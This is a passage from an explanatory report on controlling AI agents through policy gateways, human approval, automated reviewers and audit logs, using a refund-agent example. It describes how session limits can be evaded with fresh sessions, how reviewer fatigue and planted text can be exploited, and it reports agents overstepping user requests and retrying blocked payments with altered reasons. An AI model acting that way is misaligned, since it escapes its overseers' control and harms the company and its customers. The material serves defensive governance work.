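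Transfers drop out of the sum after five minutes, so an agent that repeatedly sent 2,000 and waited could move more than 570,000 in a day without breaking the rule. The company should therefore add a daily limit, which Dogwood can also express.

The lookup rule is a permission and the 3,000 rule is a prohibition, so a transfer must satisfy the lookup rule and not break the 3,000 rule. But if an administrator also adds a general permission for transfers, the lookup rule no longer has any effect, because a transfer needs only one matching permission.

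Dogwood can also cover the confidential email. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a hospital agent that may send messages to an outside service until it reads a patient's chart. The gateway then refuses outside calls for the rest of the session. Rules can also require an earlier approval, or block a transfer after the gateway has refused a related request.

### Where sequence rules go wrong

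Dogwood records a request when the gateway authorizes a call and a response when the tool completes it successfully. A rule that counts the wrong one can let an agent exceed a limit. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* gives the example of an agent that starts three $2,000 transfers at almost the same moment under a $5,000 limit. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when each transfer arrives, so all three go through. If it adds up requests, the gateway refuses the third.

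The same choice matters for the €120 refund that the agent paid twice after the payment system's confirmation got lost. The gateway had recorded the first request but no successful response, so a rule against repeating a successful refund would miss the duplicate. The company could instead refuse a second refund request for the same order number. This would also block a retry after a payment that had failed, so an employee would have to check those cases.

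AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) unintentionally shows how hard sequence rules are to write. It presents seven rules for an imaginary private bank whose agent trades for clients. The code for at least three of them does something different from the description:

| Intended rule | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Trade only in a portfolio that the client lookup returned | Compares the client's profile number and never checks the portfolio |
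| Keep the session's trades below $60,000 in total | Adds up a cost field from price lookups and ignores the trades |
| Stop trading after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser | Permits trading only when there has been no contact for 15 minutes |

The rules also combine incorrectly. The bank wants every trade to have a recent price, stay within the total and, if it is large, have the adviser's approval. But the code makes each requirement a separate permission for the same action, and one matching permission is enough to allow a trade. A large trade with a recent price could therefore go through without approval. To prevent this, the bank would have to put all the conditions into one permission or explicitly prohibit trades that fail any of them.

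Automated analysis won't catch mistakes in Dogwood rules as reliably as it does in Cedar rules. InfoQ reports that the analysis tools don't work on conditions that depend on earlier calls, which is why Amazon made Dogwood a separate language. The gateway also has to store events, and a long history can slow its decisions. A company can limit these drawbacks by keeping simple rules, such as the maximum refund, in Cedar and using Dogwood only where earlier calls matter. It should also test each Dogwood rule with sequences that the gateway should allow and sequences it should refuse.

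### When the agent starts a new session

Dogwood's history covers only one session. After two transfers of 1,000, a third in the same session fails. But if the work continues in a new session, the total starts again at zero. Five sessions can move

$$5 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

within the same five minutes, and the gateway will allow every transfer.

The gateway rejects any request without a session identification number, but the software that calls the gateway chooses that number and can avoid the session's history by using a new one. AWS warns that session limits are therefore not a security control against a determined caller.

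The problem can arise without an attacker. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, which suits most customer service agents. But if an agent pays out €57,000 overnight in 300 small refunds to different customers, each refund is in a separate session, and a limit of €3,000 per session blocks none of them.

For daily limits, AWS suggests using the same session number for all of one user's conversations. That helps, but it doesn't create a dependable total for the company:

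- The gateway separates sessions by the caller's identity as well as by number, so two agents with their own identities have separate totals.
- When an administrator adds or changes a sequence rule, the platform ends the active sessions. The next ones start with an empty history.
- The gateway can authorize only one request at a time in each session, according to AWS, so a shared session could delay a busy agent.

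Amazon's gateway has separate rate limits that can cover a caller's traffic across sessions. They limit requests, data processed by models and open connections, but not spending. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns that the gateway lets requests through if the rate-limit service fails.

The payments company could instead run its own code, which AWS calls an interceptor, at the gateway before each transfer. The code could keep a total for all sessions in a database and refuse a transfer that would exceed the limit.

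A limit in the payment system would be stronger, because that system handles every transfer, whichever agent or session it comes from, and could also cover payments that never pass through the gateway. Before sending money, it would add the amount to a shared total and refuse the payment if the total reached the limit. It would have to finish this update before checking another payment, or two simultaneous transfers could both use the same remaining allowance. In the example above, the third transfer of 1,000 would fail even if each came from a different session.

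The payment system could also refuse a second refund on the same order without relying on the agent's history. A single refund limit for the whole company might block legitimate refunds on a busy day. Separate limits for each recipient and agent would reduce that risk, and a higher company-wide limit would guard against many small payments going wrong at once.

### Quotas, accounts and regions

AWS's *Temporal policies* sets further limits on Dogwood. The table also includes two general limits from AWS's list of service quotas.

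| Subject | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Dogwood rules about history, per set of policies | 25 |
| History conditions or calculations in one rule | 3 |
| Period that a history condition can cover | 24 hours |
| Policies of all kinds, per set | 1,000 |
| Size of one policy | 10 KB |

The 24-hour maximum rules out a yearly limit, such as three goodwill refunds per customer, so the company would need to keep that count in its customer database. The maximum of 25 history rules may be enough for one refund agent, but a bank with many tools and client restrictions could reach it quickly. AWS doesn't list either maximum as adjustable.

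Dogwood can follow work between agents only if the gateway and the systems it controls are in the same Amazon account and the same region (the geographical area where the cloud service runs). If the payments company runs its French agent in Paris and its German agent in Frankfurt, Dogwood can't combine their transfers. Work may pass through the company's own software on the way, but that software must forward a token that identifies the session.

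This restriction also affects the bank that wants to keep deal information away from its traders. If an advisory agent passes a task to a trading agent within one account and region, Amazon can carry the session's identity from the first agent to the second. But the bank may prefer to keep the two departments in separate accounts for security. Dogwood then can't connect the two halves of the path, and the bank would need a shared record of who has read what, as in $\Sigma$.

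### GovernBench and the cost of caution

Amazon's documentation explains how its controls work but doesn't measure how many violations they prevent or how many legitimate requests they block. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tried to measure both for a checkpoint they had built, also called VeriWeave Govern. It allows an action, refuses it or sends it to a person for review. A prohibition overrides everything else. An action that matches no rule goes to review, whereas Cedar would refuse it.

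VeriWeave also requires evidence. For example, to install new software on a working system, an agent may have to supply an approved change request, test results and a plan for undoing the change. The system checks whether each document is current, comes from a trusted source and has a valid signature, and it doesn't accept irrelevant documents in place of a missing one.

The researchers created a test called GovernBench, with 30 sets of 2,000 artificial cases from public administration, health care, finance, software development and office work. Some cases contain attacks, such as outdated evidence, forged signatures or a harmless-looking tool that has the same effect as a forbidden one. VeriWeave gave the correct answer in 98.9 per cent of the 60,000 cases and never allowed an action that it should have stopped or sent to review. Access control based on job roles was correct in 58.6 per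 cent of cases.

The design of this comparison favours VeriWeave. The researchers wrote the rules that determined the correct answers, and those rules use the same ideas about evidence and review as their system. Simple role-based control cannot request a document or send a case to review. The result shows that VeriWeave applies its rules consistently, which is useful, but it doesn't show that a company would see the same improvement.

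The researchers also removed one part of VeriWeave at a time:

| Part removed | Cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| Evidence requirements | 28.7% |
| Priority of prohibitions over permissions | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% |
| Mandatory human review for important actions | 8.9% |
| Use of the correct version of a policy over time | 6.7% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.1% |

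The effect sizes depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers included. Still, every removal let through some actions that the complete system stopped, so the parts don't fully duplicate one another. The second row also supports Cedar's rule that a prohibition overrides any permission.

A smaller test shows more clearly how often VeriWeave delays acceptable actions. The researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and two people judged them without seeing any system's answers. They agreed on every case, allowing 80 actions, sending 20 to review and refusing 50. VeriWeave was correct in 120 cases. In the other 30, it sent an action to review that both people would have allowed, so it delayed 37.5 per cent of the 80 acceptable actions.

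Cedar and another widely used policy system, Open Policy Agent, made the same number and kind of errors. The researchers had given them equivalent policies, so the policies, not the software, probably caused the needless reviews. The researchers were also too cautious in 30 cases in their own first set of answers. They recommend more specific policies that let low-risk actions proceed without weakening the prohibitions.

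Google's language model Gemma 4 31B did better on these scenarios, with 146 correct answers. It sent one acceptable action to review, and three that it should have refused. Like VeriWeave, it allowed nothing that the two people would have stopped or reviewed. But such an error was possible in only 70 of the 150 cases, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 4 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

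Gemma wasn't tested on GovernBench's manipulated cases, so its result is weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker. A model could still help by suggesting where a policy is too cautious, while the gateway enforces fixed rules. For a refund agent, a needless review takes an employee's time and makes a customer wait, but a wrongly allowed payment may be impossible to recover. The company can therefore accept more needless reviews for large transfers than for a €20 refund to the original card.

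## When must a person approve, and how well does approval work?

A gateway can also hold a refund until an employee approves or rejects it. Neither the EU AI Act nor the GDPR requires human approval for every action, so the company must choose most of its approval steps itself. These steps protect the company only if reviewers notice problems, and experiments from 2026 suggest that reviewers often miss them.

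### Ways to supervise an agent

An employee can supervise the refund agent before, during or after its work.

| Form of oversight | In the refund case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | An employee allows every lookup and payment | Takes the most time, and attention fades |
| Approval above a threshold | An employee allows refunds over €200 | Misses harmful actions below the threshold |
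| Live monitoring with power to stop | An employee watches the totals and halts the agent if they surge | Money may leave before anyone reacts |
| Review of samples afterwards | An employee checks 50 of yesterday's refunds | Can reveal a pattern but can't prevent the payments |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three human oversight roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results.

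Companies can combine approval with other controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

Close supervision has been common so far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, which found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such frequent intervention would not suit an agent that runs for days.

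### Choosing which actions need approval

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends matching the level of approval to the risk. An agent may read data on its own, while one reviewer approves each low-risk change. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. Taken literally, this advice would require an employee to approve every €120 refund, which is much stricter than the payments company's own rule.

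Requiring approval only above a set amount is easy to explain but misses small frauds. A €110 refund to a new bank account at three in the morning deserves more attention than a €250 refund to the original card. AWS suggests also considering the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. It advises companies to use fixed rules to decide which requests need review, because text planted in a customer's message could cause a model to classify a payment as low-risk.

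A reviewer can also approve a type of action once and let later actions of that type go ahead without review. AWS accepts this for routine work if the company keeps each permission narrow and can withdraw it. The payments company might allow refunds up to €300, to the original card, for one recalled batch of headphones. If it gave a standing approval for "all refunds", no person would review any of them.

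### Setting up an approval step

Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* shows how an administrator builds an approval step in Copilot Studio. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft doesn't intend it for live business use yet. For each human stage, the administrator enters a title, the reviewer's name and the details the reviewer needs. If a stage has several reviewers, the administrator chooses whether the first response decides the outcome or everyone must approve. The workflow waits for the reviewers to respond in Teams, Outlook or Microsoft's automation portal.

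A stage can also use a model, which reads the company's instructions and documents and returns a decision with reasons. Microsoft's example handles expense claims:

1. A model screens the claim. If it rejects the claim, the process ends.
2. A fixed rule checks the amount. If it is $5,000 or less, the workflow approves the claim.
3. A manager reviews any larger claim.
4. A model checks the claim against the budget.
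5. Finance staff make the final decision before payment.

No person reviews a $4,900 claim. By default, if the model can't reach a decision, the request continues to the next stage. If that stage checks the amount, the workflow could approve a $400 claim without a decision from either the model or a person. A company should test this case and send undecided claims to an employee.

The reviewer sees the details the administrator chose to include. Someone who receives only "Refund €450, order 7731" can't judge much beyond the amount. A more useful request would show the price of the order, the original card, the proposed recipient, any earlier refunds and the customer's message. AWS recommends also storing the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences, with the main facts highlighted so the reviewer doesn't have to search through logs. The payments company should take the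 facts from its own systems where it can, because planted text may have influenced the agent's summary.

Sometimes a reviewer needs to correct a proposed action or supply more information, rather than just approve or reject it. Amazon's "return of control" feature passes the proposed tool call to an application run by the company using the agent, where an employee could correct an amount from €450 to €405. Microsoft has previewed a similar step that pauses the workflow and emails the reviewer a set of questions.

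Amazon also offers a simpler "user confirmation", which AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents as a protection against prompt injection. It suits actions that the user is the right person to approve. In the refund case, the user may be the customer, who benefits from approving the payment, so the company has to send the approval request to an employee.

The company must also decide what happens if nobody answers. AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the action is blocked. It also recommends recording who decided, when they received the request and when they answered. If these records show that one reviewer regularly approves large refunds within four seconds, the company should find out why.

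### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time, as well as the competence, information and authority that California's regulations require. In 90 seconds, an employee can check a refund against an order but can't retrace 40 steps that led to the refund.

Poor information can make approval almost useless even when the reviewer is competent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, prompts gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

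Reviewers with the authority to refuse may use it less if the company rewards the number of cases cleared per hour. Small amounts of extra work can also discourage refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took additional effort. Refusing a refund should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

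A refusal also needs a clear scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users choose between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If an employee refuses a transfer to a suspicious account, the agent should not be allowed to send the same customer a gift card instead.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. For example, the reviewer could enter the refund they think is due before the screen shows the agent's figure. Adding an explanation from the agent can increase over-reliance, and helps mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch.

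### How often reviewers catch a bad action

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026, although users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

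A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 per cent of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept 97 per cent. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary prompt with an obviously dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline that people in the field call approval fatigue.

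The testers knew that nothing in the study belonged to them, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a real product. Anthropic also used the results to promote a feature that replaces manual approval. The measured catch rate may therefore be lower than it would be in real work, but these facts don't explain the drop during sessions as easily.

People did better in a smaller experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action separately let through 40 per cent of these overreaching actions.

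Yan also had one group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. This group let through about 60 per cent of the unwanted actions. Standing rules help only if they allow or block actions without asking, but the group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at the time.

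### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at real use from late 2025 to early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

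Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing step-by-step approval with monitoring. That is plausible, but users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people discovering the setting. The study also doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

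Anthropic separately examined about a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. A model classified 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks as having some form of human involvement, but only 67 per cent on complex ones. It sometimes detected involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. It classified only 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible. If that is roughly right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action without interrupting most of an agent's work. The share would probably be higher for a refund agent, because many of its cases end in a payment.

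### From coding tools to refunds

Most of this evidence comes from software development, which differs from finance and customer service in several ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight generally relies on artificial tasks or conceptual arguments.

The shift from approval to monitoring is weak evidence for letting a payment agent act without approval. A developer can run the code, compare versions and often undo a change before customers see it. But an employee may have no similar way to check whether a customer's story about broken headphones is true, and a transfer can be impossible to recover. Anthropic itself warns that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of effort.

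The developer also usually gave the agent its task and knows what the result should look like. A refund reviewer sees a stranger's case, perhaps after dozens of others that day. But refund rules are clearer than many coding decisions, and a company can train people whose main job is to review. Given these differences, the 13.6 per cent catch rate isn't a reliable forecast for such a team. Fatigue from repeated, mostly harmless requests probably affects refund reviewers too, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to code.

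### The cost of reviewing every request

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has 200 agents, each making 30 requests for approval a day. If a reviewer spends 90 seconds on each, the daily work is

$$200 \times 30 \times 90 \text{ seconds} = 540{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 150 \text{ hours}$$

That is about 20 full-time employees. If one request in 200 is wrong, there are 30 wrong requests a day. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of them stop 18 and let 12 through.

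The company could instead send one request in ten to review and spend three minutes on each. In the next table, the extra time is assumed to raise the catch rate to 90 per cent. The result then depends on how many of the 30 wrong requests the selection rule sends to review.

| Arrangement | Hours of review | Wrong requests reviewed | Wrong requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 150 | 30 | 12 |
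| Review one in ten, with good selection | 30 | 24 | About 8 |
| Review one in ten, with poor selection | 30 | 12 | About 19 |

Selecting the right requests for review gives the company better protection with a fifth of the work, but poor selection leaves it less protected than before, because even careful reviewers can't catch problems in requests they don't receive.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 requests and then became less reliable. When every action went to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. At the best setting, 64 per cent of all actions went to review and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. These results depend on Turan's assumption about fatigue, so they don't prove that real reviewers become less reliable in this way. The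 decline among Anthropic's testers does make the assumption more credible.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by submitting many harmless requests before a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, an attack preceded by 50 harmless actions had a 40 per cent chance of success when the system sent most routine actions to review. The payments company could guard against this by limiting how many requests one customer can create and by having someone who doesn't handle the routine queue review large payments.

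### Automated reviewers

A second model can check an agent's actions without fatigue. In Claude Code's auto mode, a quick filter examines risky actions and sends suspicious ones to a slower check. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. If the second model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

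This automated reviewer blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that it had allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to 943.

The reviewer did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The reviewer usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A reviewer checking a refund agent would make the same mistake if it treated "please sort this out for the customer" as permission to pay €2,000.

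The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. If both error rates applied to the 6,000 requests above, it would stop 25 of the 30 wrong requests, let the other five through, and block about 24 good ones. Employees would then have about 50 cases a day to examine, which would take just over eight hours at ten minutes each. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports a similarly light burden. Its automated reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats.

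These are vendors' figures for coding. Automated review did less well in Yan's experiment, where it let through about 46 per cent of the unwanted actions, slightly more than when people approved each action. A company therefore needs to test automated review on its own cases before replacing human reviewers with it.

Even a more accurate automated reviewer couldn't provide the human intervention that the GDPR requires for some decisions, and it may still miss the same problems as the agent if both use the same model. Automated review works best for routine requests, which leaves people enough time to review the rest.

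### How much should a company rely on approval?

Few developers of these systems want to abolish approval. Microsoft recommends that a person take part in sensitive decisions about money, law and staff. Anthropic still advises manual review of high-stakes changes, even though its automated reviewer did better in its own test. A person can recognise an unusual case that no rule covers, such as a widow whose husband's card account is closed, and can be held accountable for the decision.

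The disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on human approval. AWS engineers, explaining why they chose Cedar, write that human approval will always have a role, but that relying on it as the main control sacrifices the agent's autonomy and can cause approval fatigue. Anthropic opposes laws that would require approval of every action and would rather focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Both companies earn more when agents work with fewer interruptions, but their argument is still sound where an agent makes thousands of requests, as the 150 hours of daily review show.

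Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as one step that a policy should require selectively, after checking what the agent has already done. They point out that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. This is a strong argument for letting the gateway decide first, because it can take those earlier actions into account.

A company can also relax approval requirements gradually after launch. An AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives compares this to "probation for a new hire" and advises keeping the option to tighten control again (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*).

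Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, whether or not anyone approved the action (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). The control has to work outside the model, since an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. For the refund agent, that means blocking its calls at the gateway as well as disabling its identity, because a token it already holds may remain valid for a while.

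Stopping the agent limits a loss but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example, 300 refunds of €190 go out overnight, spread evenly over eight hours. If an alert goes off after 20 refunds and an employee takes ten minutes to respond, about six more go out and the company loses roughly €5,000. If nobody is on duty, it loses the full €57,000. The employee also needs a list of unfinished cases, because the agent may have sent a refund without marking the order as refunded, and the next agent could pay it again.

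## What do the logs record, and can an auditor rely on them?

When a payment goes wrong despite these controls, the company has to work out what happened from its logs. Suppose the payments company's American branch requires an employee to approve any refund over $500. On 2 March its agent refunds $620 for a speaker. On 20 April the customer complains that the money never arrived, and the payment system shows that it went to a bank account she doesn't recognise. An auditor has to establish what the agent did, whether anyone approved it and who was responsible. How much the auditor can establish depends on what the company was logging when the agent made the refund.

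### What Amazon logs

CloudTrail, Amazon's service for logging requests to its cloud, automatically records changes to a gateway's set-up and keeps the records for 90 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types*. It logs the tool calls that pass through the gateway only if the company switches this on and pays extra. If nobody switched this on before 2 March, CloudTrail can show who changed the gateway in February but not that the agent paid a refund.

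Even a company that pays for these records won't find the refund amount in them. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* gives a sample record of a successful tool call, which contains the time, the name of the tool and details from the caller's token, but the word "REDACTED" replaces the tool's inputs and result. The auditor could see that the agent called the refund tool, but would have to get the $620 and the account number from the payment system and match the two records.

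Each record identifies the caller by a field in the token. AWS advises companies not to put an email address or other personal data in that field, so the auditor also needs a list that links each value to a person. Refused calls are easy to miss because these records store errors inside the response instead of in CloudTrail's usual error fields.

Traces, which follow a request through its steps, can give more detail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics, such as totals, as available by default for a gateway. To get traces, a company must set up a search service once and then switch on tracing for each gateway, according to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*. The company must also choose where to store the gateway's logs. Amazon supplies no logs by default for its built-in tools, such as the browser.

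AWS says that the platform logs every policy decision. But LOG_ONLY mode, which is meant for trial runs, logs decisions without enforcing them, so the trace could show that a refund was refused even though the agent went on to pay it. The auditor therefore has to check which mode the gateway was in on 2 March. The mode is part of the gateway's set-up, so the record of any change to it disappears after 90 days unless the company stores that record elsewhere.

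How CloudTrail logs an agent's calls to the model depends on which of two Amazon connections the agent uses. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, it logs these calls free of charge on one connection, but only on request and for a fee on the other.

### What Microsoft and GitHub log

Microsoft divides its records among several products. Entra logs sign-ins and changes to accounts. A field called `agentType` shows whether an account belongs to an agent, and `blueprintId` shows which blueprint it came from. Microsoft notes that an agent's sign-ins can appear in any of four logs, because agents sign in both for users and as themselves. A program that exports Entra's audit data must also explicitly request some of the newer agent values. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts don't cover the new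 agent types, so an alert the company wrote years ago for unusual sign-ins may miss the refund agent.

Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, records who used an AI application, when, through which agent and model, and which files the application opened. The logs include message IDs but not the text of the messages. Logging is automatic for Microsoft's own applications and for agents built in Copilot Studio. For other vendors' applications, the customer has to turn it on and pay based on the number of records.

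Agent 365 comes closest to recording the refund itself. For a Copilot Studio agent, it stores the name of the tool, the inputs and the person the agent acted for. However, Microsoft says Agent 365 receives nothing from sessions where the user hasn't signed in, so a refund agent that talks to anonymous customers would leave no record there. It also leaves out agents that serve several organisations and agents with names longer than 42 characters. Microsoft redacts sensitive data and cuts off long inputs, and its sample records have no field for approvals.

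Agent 365 starts storing data only when a company buys it or begins a trial. Microsoft deletes the data after 30 days. Agents from other vendors send only the data their developers choose.

GitHub, which hosts software code, separates an agent's actions from those of an employee such as Marta in its audit log. Each entry shows whether an agent acted and includes the user it acted for, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*. Separate entries record when a session starts, finishes or fails. A payments company could use the same fields in its own log.

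The next table shows what the auditor would find on 20 April if the company had kept the default settings. Microsoft keeps Entra's logs for up to 7 or 30 days, depending on the licence, and Copilot's audit records for 180 days.

| Record | On by default? | How long it lasts | Available on 20 April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: changes to the gateway | Yes | 90 days | Yes |
| Amazon: tool calls in CloudTrail | No, and costs extra | The company decides | No |
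| Amazon: gateway traces | No | The company decides | No |
| Entra: sign-ins and account changes | Yes | 7 to 30 days | No |
| Purview: Microsoft's applications | Yes, if auditing is on | 180 days | Yes |
| Purview: other vendors' applications | No, and costs extra | 180 days | No |
| Agent 365: tool calls | Yes, with a licence | 30 days | No |

An outside auditor who arrives the following January would find none of these records. The AI Act will require companies to keep a screening agent's logs for six months, so even 180 days is slightly too short. The company therefore has to copy the records it needs into its own storage before they expire.

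### Five conditions for a usable record

Storing more logs doesn't guarantee that the auditor can reach a conclusion. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can defend a verdict based on it. For the $620 refund, they would mean the following:

| Condition | The auditor's question | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
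| Actions are recoverable | What did the agent do? | The refund call with its amount, recipient, order number and result |
| The whole run is covered | What led up to it? | Earlier attempts, refusals, retries and approvals |
| Compliance is decidable | Did the refund follow the rule? | Every fact the rule depends on |
| Responsibility is traceable | Who or what caused it? | The chain from the customer's message through the agent and tool to the payment, including any approver |
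| Evidence is protected | Could someone have altered the record? | A way to detect changes |

A log can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Amazon's redacted entry shows that a refund call took place, but an auditor can't reconstruct the call from it. A log that contains the full call might still omit what happened before it. Suppose the gateway blocked a refund to the new account, and the agent then changed the stated reason and succeeded on a second try. If the log contains only the successful call, the refund looks routine.

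When an entry is missing, the auditor also can't tell whether the step never happened or the system failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems might record the start and end of each phase, but they treat this as an unsolved problem. Responsibility can also be hard to trace. If a complaints agent passed the case to the refund agent, the log may list only the refund agent because it made the call.

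Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five conditions, but some disputes need fewer. If the payment system showed that the money had gone to the original card, the company could probably settle the complaint without knowing what the agent had read. All five matter when someone contests the facts or the company suspects that the same fault has affected other refunds.

### Why one missing field can defeat a large log

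A company might require approval for refunds over $500 while its log stores only the time, agent, order number, amount, recipient and result of each refund. The log entry for a $620 refund would then be the same whether or not an employee approved it, so no person or program could tell from the log whether the company followed the rule.

Nian and colleagues write this result as

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

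Here $\pi$ is the rule, $\mathcal{L}$ is the log, and $\bot$ means that the log isn't enough to tell whether the rule was followed. Storing more entries wouldn't help, because they would lack the same field. An auditor can still use the log to clear a refund of $120, which needs no approval, but can't tell whether any refund above $500 complied, and the rule restricts only those refunds.

The auditor might find the approval in an email, but the email would have to match the payment. An employee who agreed to refund $620 to the original card didn't approve a transfer to a new bank account. Each approval entry should therefore state the approver, amount, recipient and time, and the payment entry should refer to it.

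The record also needs to identify which version of the rule applied. If the branch lowered its limit from $1,000 to $500 in April, the refund in March didn't need approval. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that never overwrites the definition of an action and links each record to the version in force when the system made the decision. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is testing the system with a few customers. Their paper describes the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

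These methods work for rules that a computer can check by comparing facts. An auditor can't tell as easily from a log whether an agent pressured a customer to accept a voucher, because someone has to read the conversation and judge it.

### When entries are missing without anyone noticing

A log can also lack entries that its vendor says it contains. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes give a user information from a file without recording the access in the audit log. A company investigating a leak could have searched the log, found no entry and wrongly concluded that nobody had used Copilot to read the file.

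Korman had reported the problem in July, and Microsoft fixed it in August by updating the service, so customers had nothing to install. According to Korman, Microsoft decided not to notify them. The fix couldn't recreate the missing entries, so a company can't assume that its Copilot records from before mid-August 2025 are complete.

A separate problem affected the records of changes that administrators and developers make to agents in Copilot Studio. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change which Microsoft said it logged did not appear in the audit log in August and September 2025. They included changes to an agent's sign-in requirements and to its logging. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but two later appeared only some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the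 fault.

Oswal and Cadeddu admit to a similar failure in their own system. A program that was supposed to verify the records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It issued a warning only when it found a problem, so the lack of warnings didn't show that the records were intact. A company can guard against this by making a harmless test refund every day and checking that the expected entry arrives. It should also alter a copy of the log from time to time and check that the verification program detects the change.

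### Hash-linked and signed records

To protect entries from later changes, a company can link them with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Even a small change to the text gives a different code. The system calculates the code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

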